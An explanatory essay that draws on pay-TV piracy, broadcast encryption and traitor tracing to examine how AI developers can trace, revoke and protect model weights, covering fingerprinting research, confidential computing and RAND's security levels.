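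The appeals court held that NDS had won in practice, because the case was about the massive breach of EchoStar's system and NDS had defended itself successfully on that point. It also held that EchoStar owed NDS $17.9 million in lawyers' fees. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2012. Under the *Amended Final Judgment*, EchoStar recovered $1,922.01, and NDS received close to $19 million in costs, according to Digital TV Europe's *NDS claims win in Echostar case* (2012).

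More than eleven years after the posting, EchoStar had replaced every card, paid its opponent's lawyers, and failed to prove its account of who was behind the leak. A developer that finds its weights on a public website could easily end up in the same position. It might suspect somebody but be unable to show which customer, employee or intruder had taken the weights.

### From copied cards to copied pictures

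To clone a card, a pirate needs the long-term secrets stored inside it. As the chips improved, extracting those secrets became expensive, and pirates turned to methods that left the card intact.

Control-word sharing was already possible in the 1990s, but it was slow. One person recorded the control words from a genuine card and posted them online, and others used them to unscramble programmes they had taped. Anderson calls this a minor nuisance, because few viewers would buy or build the adapter it required. Once fast home internet made live sharing possible, a pirate needed only a paid-up subscription and a modified receiver, and no longer had to break anything in the card.

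Re-streaming requires even less. The pirate subscribes, lets the card and receiver decrypt the channel, captures the video and sends it over the internet to customers, who need no dish, card or decoder. Longer keys and better chips don't prevent this, because the pirate doesn't need to extract a key.

The cost of sending the data helps explain the order in which these methods spread. With the control words at 6.4 bits a second and the picture at 5 million, a pirate with 10,000 viewers has to send

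control words: 10,000 × 6.4 = 64,000 bits a second

picture: 10,000 × 5,000,000 = 50 billion bits a second

An early home broadband line could carry the first, but the second requires a commercial network of servers, which became affordable much later. The broadcaster can also look for those servers, since the pirate has to rent them from somebody.

The card could keep a key secret, but its owners also needed to control what happened to a programme that a paying customer was entitled to see, and the card could not do that.

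### What the law could reach

For much of the 1990s, the pirates' best protection was to operate from a country whose laws didn't stop them. In Canada, copying pay-TV cards did not become a crime until 2002. In Ireland, the industry sued a pirate and lost, and for a while sellers there supplied the whole of Europe. Broadcasters lobbied for European legislation to override the Irish position, and after several years this led to a 1998 EU directive on services protected by conditional access. It required member states to ban the commercial manufacture, import, sale, installation and advertising of equipment for watching such services without permission. It did not oblige governments to punish people for having a pirate card at home.

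Pirate businesses were probably the right target. They have to advertise, take payments and keep customers supplied with new cards, all of which leaves evidence. Viewers are much harder to catch because a satellite receiver only receives signals. DirecTV tried anyway by pursuing people who had bought smartcard equipment, some of whom had lawful uses for it. The digital-rights group EFF announced in *Satellite TV Giant Will No Longer Prosecute Users for Mere Possession* that, after negotiations, the company had agreed to stop suing people solely for buying card readers and programmers.

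Similar laws would help a developer against a company that sold access to a stolen model. They would do little against a foreign intelligence service, which doesn't need customers and whose government is unlikely to extradite its staff. They also wouldn't recover a file that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Is it pointless to try?

In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the software engineer Alec Muffett draws a much gloomier lesson from the history of leaks. RAND advises that protecting frontier models from theft will become more important as they become more capable. Muffett thinks it will become less important, and cites earlier attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography, and the copying of music and films.

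Unix is the main example. AT&T owned it and let universities have the source code under severe legal restrictions, which people largely ignored. Enthusiasts copied and hoarded the code. This lasted from about 1975 until about 1995, when Linux, which anyone could read and change, became a credible replacement and most commercial versions of Unix died out. Muffett sees AI going the same way but faster, because within two years of the first leak of a major company's model, people were running models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 PCs. Muffett thinks RAND's recommendations would be fine for a personnel database, but that a company that relies on secrecy and regulation to stay ahead will lose to one that gives its work away and keeps improving it.

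This may well be right as commercial advice, but it is weaker than it looks as evidence that nobody can keep weights secret. AT&T gave its source code to many universities, full of people who wanted to read it, which is closer to publishing a model than to serving one through an API. Linux's programmers wrote a new system that did the same job as Unix, rather than stealing a copy. Unix lost its value because of that competitor, and would have done so even if every university had kept the code secret.

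The cryptography example has a similar problem. A cryptographic method fits in a short paper, and someone who understands it can write the program again, but understanding how a large model works isn't enough to reproduce its weights without repeating the training.

Music and films come closest to pay-TV, and their later history partly contradicts Muffett. Companies that sold copies to the public did fail to control them. Anderson describes how software firms tried one form of copy protection after another, and hobbyists kept removing it. Much of the industry, he says, then began keeping some or all of each program on its own servers and selling subscriptions. In 2008 he suggested that this might be "the ultimate copyright protection", and in 2020 he noted that the industry had since converged on it. An AI developer that serves its model through an API starts with this arrangement, which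 software companies adopted after decades of piracy.

Muffett's argument is also about competition, while much of the concern about stolen weights is about misuse. Muffett is right that guarding a model becomes pointless once an equally capable one is free to download, since a theft then adds little danger. Until then, delay is useful. AT&T's restrictions did not keep the code secret for 20 years, but a developer that kept a dangerous model secret for even two years would give others time to prepare for its equivalents.

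### Five per cent, or one copy

The pay-TV record also supports a more optimistic reading, that the business survived despite years of leaks from the cards. DirecTV's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Results of Operations and Financial Condition* shows operating losses of $273 million in 2000 and $222 million in 2001, when piracy was rife, then profits of $249 million in 2002 and $459 million in 2003. But the company attributed the 2002 turnaround mainly to higher revenue and cheaper recruitment of subscribers, and did not mention piracy when discussing the result.

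Piracy was bearable because replacing the cards cost DirecTV little compared with its revenue and what it spent on winning new subscribers, which was about $1.5 billion in 2002. The replacement cost "several tens of millions" of dollars. Even at $90 million, the top of that range, it came to 1.4% of 2002 revenue. DirecTV grew from 9.1 million subscribers at the end of 2000 to 12.2 million at the end of 2003. Pay-TV in the United States peaked in 2008, when 75% of households had it, and Anderson attributes the decline since then to Netflix and other legal streaming services.

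A broadcaster can live with this because its losses grow in proportion to the number of people who cheat. If 1% of households watch without paying, it loses at most about 1% of its revenue, whether it serves a thousand homes or ten million. For a developer that wants no copy of its weights to escape, the number of machines matters a great deal. Suppose it installs a model at *N* sites, and each has an independent chance *p* of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then

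1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

The chances per site in this table are invented for illustration.

| Number of sites | Chance of a leak if each site has a 0.1% risk | Chance of a leak if each site has a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

A broadcaster would be delighted if only one customer in a thousand broke its security each year, but at that rate a developer with a thousand sites would have a worse than even chance of keeping its secret for a year. Real sites would not be independent, because they would use similar machines and share the same flaws. A year with no leaks is therefore somewhat more likely than the table suggests, but a thief who succeeds at one site could repeat the theft at others.

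Whether one stolen copy is intolerable depends on what the model can do and who takes it. Even if the model is dangerous, whoever runs it needs the hardware, and a government that steals the weights may prefer to keep them to itself. But the developer has to decide where to put the weights without knowing who might steal them.

Anderson and Kuhn looked at nuclear weapons, a field in which a single loss is plainly intolerable. American designers assume that a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its own technicians, to get one that works. They therefore build in mechanisms that wreck the weapon if someone tampers with it. They also have rival laboratories try to defeat the protection before anyone relies on it, whereas in pay-TV this testing was left to the pirates. Even with these protections, the armed forces don't leave the weapons alone with a possible thief,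 but post guards and hold surprise inspections. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered that the 7,000 American warheads then in countries from Turkey to Germany be brought under positive control or withdrawn.

According to Anderson and Kuhn, these arrangements had so far kept rogue governments from stealing a bomb, but they were far more expensive and inconvenient than even a major bank would accept. A company that rents AI machines to ordinary businesses would have trouble getting its customers to accept armed guards and surprise inspections.

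## Can a broadcaster or a model developer contain the damage from one broken device?

A company that can't physically guard every device should assume that somebody will eventually open one. It can limit what that person gains by giving every device different keys, so that the secrets from one don't work in the others. It can also revoke a device by encrypting later messages so that the device can't read them. To know which device to revoke, it needs a way to trace a leak to its source.

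With ordinary pay-TV cards, a broadcaster could only partly contain the damage from one broken card, because all the cards shared a service key and a pirate could block or ignore an EMM sent to disable one. The broadcaster could instead send a new service key to every other card separately, but that took hours. Cryptographers therefore looked for a quicker way to exclude a device, however much its owner had altered it.

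### Choosing who can read a broadcast

*Broadcast Encryption* (Fiat and Naor, 1994) considers a centre that gives users their keys when they join and later sends messages that only some of them should be able to read. The authorised group changes all the time. If every user has a different key, the centre must encrypt each message separately for every member of the group, which makes the transmission very long. If the centre instead creates a key for every possible group, it encrypts each message only once, but users must store a key for every group they might belong to. With 20 users, that is 2<sup>19</sup>, or 524,288, keys each.

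Their solution was to decide in advance how many excluded users might cooperate. The simplest scheme protects against an excluded user acting alone. For each user, the centre creates a key and gives it to everybody except that user. Suppose the subscribers are Ann, Bob, Carol and Dave, and the centre wants to exclude Carol and Dave. It combines the key that Carol lacks with the key that Dave lacks, and encrypts the message with the result. Ann and Bob have both keys, while Carol and Dave are each missing one. But if Carol and Dave share their keys, they can read the message too.

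Protection against larger coalitions requires more storage and transmission. To withstand any *k* cooperating users out of *n*, Fiat and Naor's main scheme needs on the order of *k* log *k* log *n* stored keys per user and *k*<sup>2</sup> log<sup>2</sup> *k* log *n* transmitted messages. Both quantities therefore grow much faster with the size of the coalition than with the size of the audience.

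### Revocation trees

*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) removed the need to guess the number of cheats. Its schemes are meant for devices such as DVD players, which are not constantly online and can't update their keys. Such a player has to derive the key to a disc from the disc itself and the secrets installed at the factory.

The complete-subtree scheme arranges receivers like the players in a knockout tournament. The receivers are along the bottom, neighbouring pairs meet at a junction, and pairs of junctions meet at higher ones, up to a single junction at the top. Every receiver and every junction has its own random key. A receiver stores its own key and the keys of all the junctions on its path to the top.

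With eight receivers, number 3 stores four keys: its own, one it shares with number 4, one it shares with numbers 1, 2 and 4, and one that all eight have. To revoke number 3, the centre stops using those four keys. It encrypts the key to the new message three times, once with the key shared by numbers 5 to 8, once with the key shared by numbers 1 and 2, and once with number 4's own key. Number 3 can't open any of these copies, and every other receiver can open exactly one.

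The subset-difference scheme also allows groups such as "everyone under this junction except everyone under that lower one". It can revoke number 3 with a single copy, addressed to all eight receivers except number 3. But each receiver now belongs to too many groups to store a key for each, so it stores a smaller set of secrets called labels and calculates the keys from them when needed. A one-way function turns the label of a junction into labels for the two places below it, so a receiver can calculate the labels below one it holds, but not those above. For every junction above a receiver, the centre gives it the labels just off the path down to its own place. From these it can calculate the key of any group that includes it, but not of a group that excludes it.

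For *N* receivers, of which *r* are revoked, and with logarithms to base 2, the costs are:

complete subtree: at most *r* × log(*N*/*r*) copies, and log *N* + 1 stored keys

subset difference: at most 2*r* − 1 copies, and ½(log *N*)<sup>2</sup> + ½ log *N* + 1 stored labels

Suppose the centre revokes 1,000 of 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) receivers. The complete-subtree scheme then needs at most 1,000 × log<sub>2</sub>(1,048.576), or about 10,034, copies, and each receiver stores 20 + 1 = 21 keys. The subset-difference scheme needs at most 2,000 − 1 = 1,999 copies, but each receiver stores 200 + 10 + 1 = 211 labels.

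| Method | Encrypted copies of the key, at most | Secrets stored in each receiver |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each receiver | 1,047,576 | 1 |
| Complete subtree | 10,034 | 21 |
| Subset difference | 1,999 | 211 |

Subset difference needs only about 1,250 copies on average if the revoked receivers are scattered at random. At 16 bytes each, even the maximum of 1,999 copies takes up only about 32 kilobytes. The 211 labels take up 3.4 kilobytes, which is little for a disc player but would have filled most or all of the permanent memory of a 1990s pay-TV card.

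Naor and colleagues compared their subset difference scheme with the one then used for DVD Audio, which set aside 3 megabytes of each disc for revoking devices. In that space, the existing scheme could revoke about 10,000 devices and subset difference up to 250,000, partly because it can exclude all of one manufacturer's devices together. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar (2012), in *Complete tree subset difference broadcast encryption scheme and its analysis*, call subset difference the most popular broadcast encryption scheme and mention a proposal to use it for Blu-ray and HD-DVD discs.

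Revocation only affects messages the centre encrypts afterwards. A revoked player can still play every disc its owner bought before the revocation. A revoked subscriber might also record the encrypted broadcasts, sign up again under a new number and decrypt the recordings with the new keys. To prevent this, Naor and colleagues suggest treating every unassigned number as revoked, which adds at most 20 copies in the example above.

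### Tracing a pirate decoder

Chor, Fiat and Naor (1994), in *Tracing Traitors*, proposed a way to find out whose keys are inside a pirate decoder. They called a customer who supplies such keys a traitor. Tracing would be easy if every customer had an entirely different key, but then the broadcaster would have to send a separate copy for each customer. A traitor-tracing scheme instead gives each customer a different selection of keys from a shared pool.

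*Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Naor and Pinkas, 1998) describes one version of traitor tracing. The broadcaster arranges its keys in a table with many rows and 4*k* keys in each row, where *k* is the largest number of traitors it expects to cooperate. Each customer gets one key from every row, chosen at random and in secret. For each short block of the programme, the broadcaster picks a row and encrypts the block's key separately under every key in that row, so each customer can open one of the copies. A pirate decoder needs keys from most of the rows, or the picture will keep failing.

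When the broadcaster obtains a pirate decoder, it determines which key the decoder uses in each row and gives a mark to every customer who has that key. If *k* traitors built the decoder together, at least one of them supplied 1/*k* or more of its keys. An innocent customer has only a 1/(4*k*) chance of having any given key in the decoder, so on average they collect at most a quarter as many marks as that traitor. With enough rows, the customer with the most marks is almost certainly a traitor.

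The drawback of this scheme is the number of rows it needs. For a million customers and up to 1,000 traitors, it requires 53,000 keys per customer and 4,000 encrypted copies with each block. A compromise version needs 10,000 keys per customer and 64,500 copies. The best earlier scheme, from Chor and colleagues, needed only 496 keys per customer but more than 21 million copies, which is more than if each of the million customers had a separate key. Naor and Pinkas made most of their saving by ignoring decoders that work less than three-quarters of the time. This is sensible for television, since hardly anyone would pay for a decoder that loses every fourth minute of a film.

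The broadcaster can trace a traitor, a customer who supplied keys to the pirates, without opening the pirate decoder. In the method of Naor and colleagues, it feeds the decoder test messages in which random numbers replace the key for some groups of receivers, and observes when the decoder stops working. This identifies a group that contains a traitor. The broadcaster splits that group in two and tests again, until it finds either a single receiver or a way to encrypt broadcasts that shuts out the pirate decoder but not legitimate receivers. Disabling the decoder is often enough for the broadcaster, even if it never learns who supplied the keys. Fiat and Naor had already suggested combining tracing with exclusion, so that the broadcaster traces a traitor, excludes that customer from the next broadcast, and repeats the process until the pirate decoder is useless.

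All these schemes trace keys. Naor and Pinkas did not try to stop customers from passing on the decrypted programme, because they thought a pirate television station would be too expensive and risky to be worth running. Re-streaming has since made passing on programmes much cheaper. The assumption suits AI models even less, because a thief who has the decrypted weights no longer needs any key.

### Revoking a model

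Separate keys protect a developer less than a broadcaster, because every copy of a model decrypts to the same weights. Key trees are also of little use to the developer, at least when its customers are companies. With 1,000 sites, it can encrypt a 16-byte key separately for each one and send 16 kilobytes in total. To revoke a site, it leaves out that site's copy of the key. The trees would be more useful to a manufacturer with a model on a hundred million phones.

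In either case, revocation can keep a customer from getting the next model, or from running the current one if the machine needs a regularly renewed key. This is a real penalty for a business that depends on the model, but the developer would want the contract to allow it. *Copyright and DRM* describes a 1993 case in which a British court convicted the director of a software company whose customers had to enter unlock codes regularly. He had used this mechanism to enforce payment of a disputed invoice.

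But the developer can't recall weights that somebody has already copied out of the machine. Revocation is therefore much more useful against a customer who breaks the contract but still depends on the developer than against a thief who wanted this particular model.

### Finding out whose copy leaked

Developers have already lost control of models that they gave to selected outsiders. Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*). In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. According to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025), it was a proprietary model that its developer had shared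 privately for early access. The developer, the French company Mistral, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of one of its early-access customers. By the time Mistral identified that customer, anyone could download the file.

If every customer has an identical copy, the developer can't tell from the leaked file alone whose copy it was. A fingerprint is a mark hidden in a model's weights, commonly one that makes the model give an unusual answer to a secret question. Most fingerprinting schemes establish only who owns the model. To trace a leak, the developer has to put a different mark in each customer's copy. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this requires more fingerprints and lets customers attack the marks by pooling their copies.

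Liu and colleagues designed their marks for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The owner gives each customer a codeword, by default 16 positions with one of four symbols in each. The owner trains a small adjustment to the weights for each symbol in each position, 64 in all, and adds the 16 for a customer's codeword to that customer's copy. This is much like the table of keys in traitor tracing, where each customer gets one entry from each row. The 64 adjustments are enough for about 4.3 billion codewords, and a new customer's copy needs no further training. When the owner enters a secret trigger phrase, the router picks an expert that reveals one symbol.

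In tests on five models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues identified every one of up to 10,000 simulated customers from the weights of an unaltered copy. When they could only send questions and read the text answers, they recovered 234 of 240 codewords in full. On average, the marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy in four kinds of task, but one model's reading comprehension score fell from 45.7% to 38.3%. A developer competing to sell the best model may find that loss unacceptable.

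### Do the marks survive?

A thief may change the weights to remove a mark or to make the model more useful. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) surveys the usual tests of whether a mark survives such changes. They cover further training on new data (fine-tuning), combining the model with another one (merging), and compression, such as storing each weight less precisely (quantization) or deleting some weights (pruning).

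Fine-tuning was long the main test, and results vary widely. Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98% of the code positions after ordinary fine-tuning. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly. But in tests reported in *KinGuard* (2026), fine-tuning completely erased the marks of an older scheme, Chain&Hash. The marks in *ForgetMark* (2026) faded gradually as training continued, so a thief who kept adapting the model would weaken them even without meaning to.

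Merging also quickly erased Chain&Hash and another older scheme, while the success rate of KinGuard's own fingerprint stayed near 100%. ForgetMark's marks resisted merging too. *FPEdit* (2025) reports near-perfect survival when the weights were compressed to 8 or 4 bits each. Liu and colleagues could still read their marks from weights compressed to as few as 3 bits each, and after removing half of the least-used experts in the marked layers.

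*SEAL* (2025) reports an average error rate across several of these changes and distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on the marked model's answers. When the owner could inspect the weights, 0.95% of the mark's bits came out wrong. That is two or three errors in a 256-bit mark, few enough to tell customers apart easily if their codes differ widely.

Most of these tests measure whether the marks survive ordinary changes to the model, not deliberate attempts to defeat them by a thief who knows about them. Nasery and colleagues tested ten fingerprint schemes against a hostile host who runs the stolen model as a service and lets the owner only ask it questions. Nine schemes failed 94 to 100% of the checks and the tenth failed 65%, while the model stayed useful to its customers. FPEdit, which had done so well under compression, failed every check. This is strong evidence against relying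 on questions alone. Liu and colleagues prefer to read the mark from the weights, which the owner might obtain through a court order or by buying a copy on the grey market. The owner could do this after a public leak, but is unlikely to get the weights if an intelligence service keeps them to itself.

Customers can also average the weights of their copies to blur the marks. *BlackCATT* (2026) studies this in federated learning, where many participants train a model together and each receives a copy, and finds that embedding a different mark in each copy is not enough. Liu and colleagues chose their codewords so that a mixture could still be traced to the copies that went into it. With 100 customers and the default code, they identified at least one culprit in every trial with up to 30 pooled copies. With 10,000 customers the limit fell to five, though a larger set of symbols raised it to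 20. They accuse nobody when the evidence is ambiguous. Five companies are unlikely to conspire to leak a model they all pay for, but a single intruder could break into several of them.

Even a perfectly legible mark shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. *ZK-Trace* (2026) acknowledges that its scheme cannot distinguish a leak by the recipient from a leak by the server that issued the copy, since both have had it. Naor and Pinkas mention a similar worry that a dishonest pay-TV broadcaster could build a pirate decoder with an honest customer's keys and then pretend to discover it, though they saw little evidence that companies did such things. With an AI model on a customer's premises, the suspects include the customer's staff, the technicians who service the machine, and the developer's own employees. If an outsider broke in and stole the model, the mark would still point to the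 customer.

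## How can a model run on a machine whose owner is not trusted with the weights?

Tracing and revocation come too late once the weights have leaked. To prevent a leak, the developer needs a machine that can calculate with the weights without its owner being able to read them. Passwords and file permissions don't protect the weights from the owner, who can log in as administrator, install software and copy anything on the disk.

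The usual answer is confidential computing, which protects data during processing by running the work in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware keeps the TEE's memory separate from everything else on the machine, including the administrator's programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that hardware has to do this because someone who controlled the operating system could load software that switched off a software-only protection.

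### From an encrypted file to an answer

The developer first encrypts the weights under a data key. It then encrypts the data key under a second key, the wrapping key, which stays in a key service, a server that decides who may have the data key. In the notation used earlier for the ECM and EMM,

stored file = E(data key, weights)

wrapped key = E(wrapping key, data key)

The customer can keep the encrypted file and the wrapped key on an ordinary disk, because both are useless without the wrapping key. Pay-TV uses the same kind of chain, in which the service key decrypts the control word.

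Next, a program on the customer's machine starts the TEE. Depending on the hardware, the TEE may hold a single program or a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor blocks outside requests to read the TEE's memory and disables the debugging tools that would let an administrator pause the program and inspect it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, describes a memory encryption engine, which encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it only when the processor needs it for a calculation.

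At this point the program in the TEE contains no secrets. It is a general loader that can fetch and run many different models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn developers not to hide secrets in it, since the customer has the program file and can reverse-engineer it. The loader communicates with the rest of the machine only through one channel, which its designers define in advance.

The hardware then calculates hashes of the start-up process, the operating system and the loader. A hash is a short number that changes if even one byte of the original changes. The hardware puts these hashes into an attestation and signs it with a private key that only the hardware has. The attestation also includes a temporary public key, whose matching private key exists only inside this TEE.

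The TEE sends the attestation and the wrapped key to the key service. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list that the developer has approved. If everything matches, it unwraps the data key and sends it back in a form that only this TEE can open:

reply = E(temporary public key, data key)

The key service's reply travels over the customer's network, but the customer can't read it. If they have altered the loader so that it copies the weights to disk, its measurements differ from the approved loader's and the key service won't send the key. If they run the approved loader on an ordinary computer, they have no valid hardware signature to send.

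The TEE uses the data key to decrypt the weights into its protected memory, and the model can then run. Questions and answers both travel through the channel. When a cloud company is the host, the user can also request the attestation, check it, and encrypt each question so that only the TEE can read it. This protects the user's data from the host much as the rest of the procedure protects the weights.

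The memory's encryption key is temporary, so the TEE can't rely on it to keep a secret through a restart. Confidential AI's vendor blog post *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that machines in a large installation start and stop all the time and need a way to share a longer-lasting secret. The key service provides this, and the developer can refuse the key at the next restart.

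A pay-TV card already contains the operator's secret when it reaches the customer. The AI machine improves on this by arriving without the developer's key, but it does contain one lasting secret, the key with which the hardware signs attestations. Someone who extracted this key could forge an attestation for a TEE that didn't exist, and the key service would send them the data key. The signing key therefore plays roughly the same role as the card's secret, except that it belongs to the hardware's manufacturer and many developers may depend on it at once.

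In a passage that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, the Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry group) aims to make reading a TEE's contents "not an economically or logically viable attack", but doesn't promise to make it impossible. The EBU group set much the same goal for pay-TV. That goal is less reassuring for weights, because a government might be willing to spend far more on stealing a model than any pirate could earn from a television channel.

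### Who runs the key service, and who checks the software

Under this procedure, the key service decides who gets the key instead of the customer's machine, so it matters a lot where that service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the key service of the cloud company that hosts the model, which may already be able to check attestations from the company's own hardware. But a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access policy, give themselves permission and decrypt the weights without having to break into a TEE. The cloud company itself could also bypass the policy.

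The developer can instead run the key service on its own machine. This removes the risk posed by the cloud account, but the developer then has to build a secure key service and check the attestations correctly, both of which are difficult. The TEE also has to reach the service over an outside network.

A third possibility is to put the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. But some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so they would have to stay on all the time to keep the key.

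A customer with strict rules about outside connections may want to run the key service in its own building, but it would then be approving its own access to the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic in effect advise against this arrangement, writing that the developer's assurance fails if another party controls the key service and only software policies protect it.

One suggestion for especially risky models is to keep the key service disconnected and switch it on only when a trusted execution environment (TEE) needs to load the weights. The developer should also log every use of the service so it can investigate unexpected requests.

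The loader handles both the developer's weights and the customer's questions, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone be able to read its source code. But if only one party compiles the program, that party could add code that isn't in the published source. A reproducible build lets each party compile the source separately and confirm that the results are identical.

The list of approved software also needs maintenance. Suppose someone finds a flaw in version 3 of the loader and the developer releases version 4. If version 3 stays on the list, an attacker can start it, receive the key because the attestation accurately reports approved software, and then use the flaw to reach the weights.

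### Getting the weights to the accelerator

All this is easier on a CPU, the machine's general-purpose processor, than on an accelerator. Accelerators are often GPUs, chips first developed for graphics. A GPU is a separate device, so a TEE on the CPU doesn't automatically protect weights sent to the GPU.

Some accelerators have their own trusted execution environment (TEE). In the stricter of two designs, only the accelerator can obtain the data key, which decrypts the weights. The CPU passes along encrypted weights it cannot read, so no program on the CPU needs protection. In the other design, the CPU also has a TEE, where it decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them before sending them to the accelerator, which decrypts them again.

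If the accelerator has no native protection, a designer can bridge the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) to it, either by having the hardware reserve the accelerator for that TEE or by treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE. The second method is simpler but puts an entire operating system, including any flaws, inside the protected area. In both cases, the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that bridging does not fully protect the weights, and that the accelerator still needs memory encryption and a way to disable its debugging features.

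| Design | Where the weights are readable | On the way from CPU to accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on the accelerator only | Accelerator | Encrypted |
| TEEs on both | CPU and accelerator | Encrypted |
| CPU's TEE bridged to the accelerator | CPU, accelerator and the link between them | Unencrypted |

Bridging may be acceptable in a well-guarded data centre, where the main worry is an administrator who logs in remotely. It looks like a poor choice for a machine in the customer's building, because the customer has physical access to the link.

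Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Nvidia's H100 GPU as an example of native protection. But Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, found that memory isolation and code checks on Blackwell, a later generation of Nvidia chips, still depend on a TEE in the CPU. An attacker who defeats the CPU's protection may therefore be able to defeat the GPU's as well.

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can block the host from accessing their memory, whatever software the host runs. They also want encryption on the connections between accelerators, which the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper left out. They advise developers to approach manufacturers while the chip's architecture can still change, because these features take years to design in.

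Another gap resembles the trouble Anderson had with bank security modules, where commands that the module correctly accepted could produce a dangerous result. An accelerator that runs only authorised operations may still leak data if someone combines them in an unexpected way. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They mention two possible remedies. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's software attests to the sequence of tasks as well as to each task. Alternatively, a developer could merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these can't leak the weights, alone or together. That wouldn't require the chip manufacturer's help, but it could make the developer's software more complicated.

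Vendors' promises also cover less than they may seem to. Amazon says it designed its Nitro system so that its operators have no access to customers' data, and it includes this in its terms of service. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an outside company checked the claim. The design helps against a dishonest Amazon employee, but an on-premises machine also has to withstand attacks by the customer. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from their promises. The RAND guide repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but this is a sales claim, and a developer shouldn't rely on it for hardware whose maker promises less.

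### What RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5

The protection needed depends on who might try to steal the weights. In 2024 RAND defined five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 should stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can probably stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. SL4 is meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, and SL5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

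RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) includes confidential computing "when available", and RAND sets three conditions for it. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated in the TEE and never leave it. The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. RAND noted that GPUs did not meet the first condition at the time, citing a 2023 Nvidia document on the H100.

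| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A physically separate setup with a few controlled connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices built for AI models |
| Guarding | No one or two people can reach the setup without further approval | Several armed guards, and nobody works on the system alone |
| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

RAND also wants the hardware at SL4 to limit how much data can leave, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is

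1,000,000,000,000 bytes × 5% ÷ 365 = about 137 million bytes a day

At six bytes a word, the model could still write about 23 million words a day, or 2,300 for each employee of a company with 10,000 staff. That might be enough for employees who ask a few questions, but probably not for those who give the model long automated tasks. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 years to copy the file. Compressing the file to half its size would cut this to ten years, and RAND advises allowing for compression when setting such limits. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered rate limits an extremely useful precaution, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use.

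An on-premises machine is hard to reconcile with SL4, because RAND says that third parties must never have access to the weights or the protected setup, and the customer's staff are third parties. The rule could still work if the protected setup were a single sealed device that the staff couldn't open, and RAND allows for a setup that small.

At SL5, RAND expected every model in public use, including those on customers' premises, to run on a specialised hardware security module. The module resembles the device the forum commenter proposed, which runs the model and keeps the weights inside, but RAND adds a tamper-proof case and allows limited further training. RAND knew of no such device and wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible".

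These levels are less precise than they look. RAND did not intend them as a standard, and its experts disagreed most about the top two. Some believed SL3's measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with AI models.

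By 2026 SL5 had a draft standard, the document by Thiergart and colleagues. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, whose participants include AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort towards the same goal. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far developers still have to go. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, gave a personal estimate that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

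The draft (version 0.1, March 2026) deals mainly with things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware. It assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

Against such an attacker, the draft proposes that developers keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connections. The cables out of an enclave would be too slow to carry the weights away in a useful time. The draft's main example is a company close to automating its own AI research, which would earn more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. A machine on a customer's premises is almost the opposite, since the customer wants the model nearby and the developer's guards are somewhere else.

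### Conditional access for weights

The nearest published equivalent of a pay-TV conditional-access system is the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released it in September 2026 as an open specification with software and a set of tests. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique on its purpose: "WCM protects the model from the customer."

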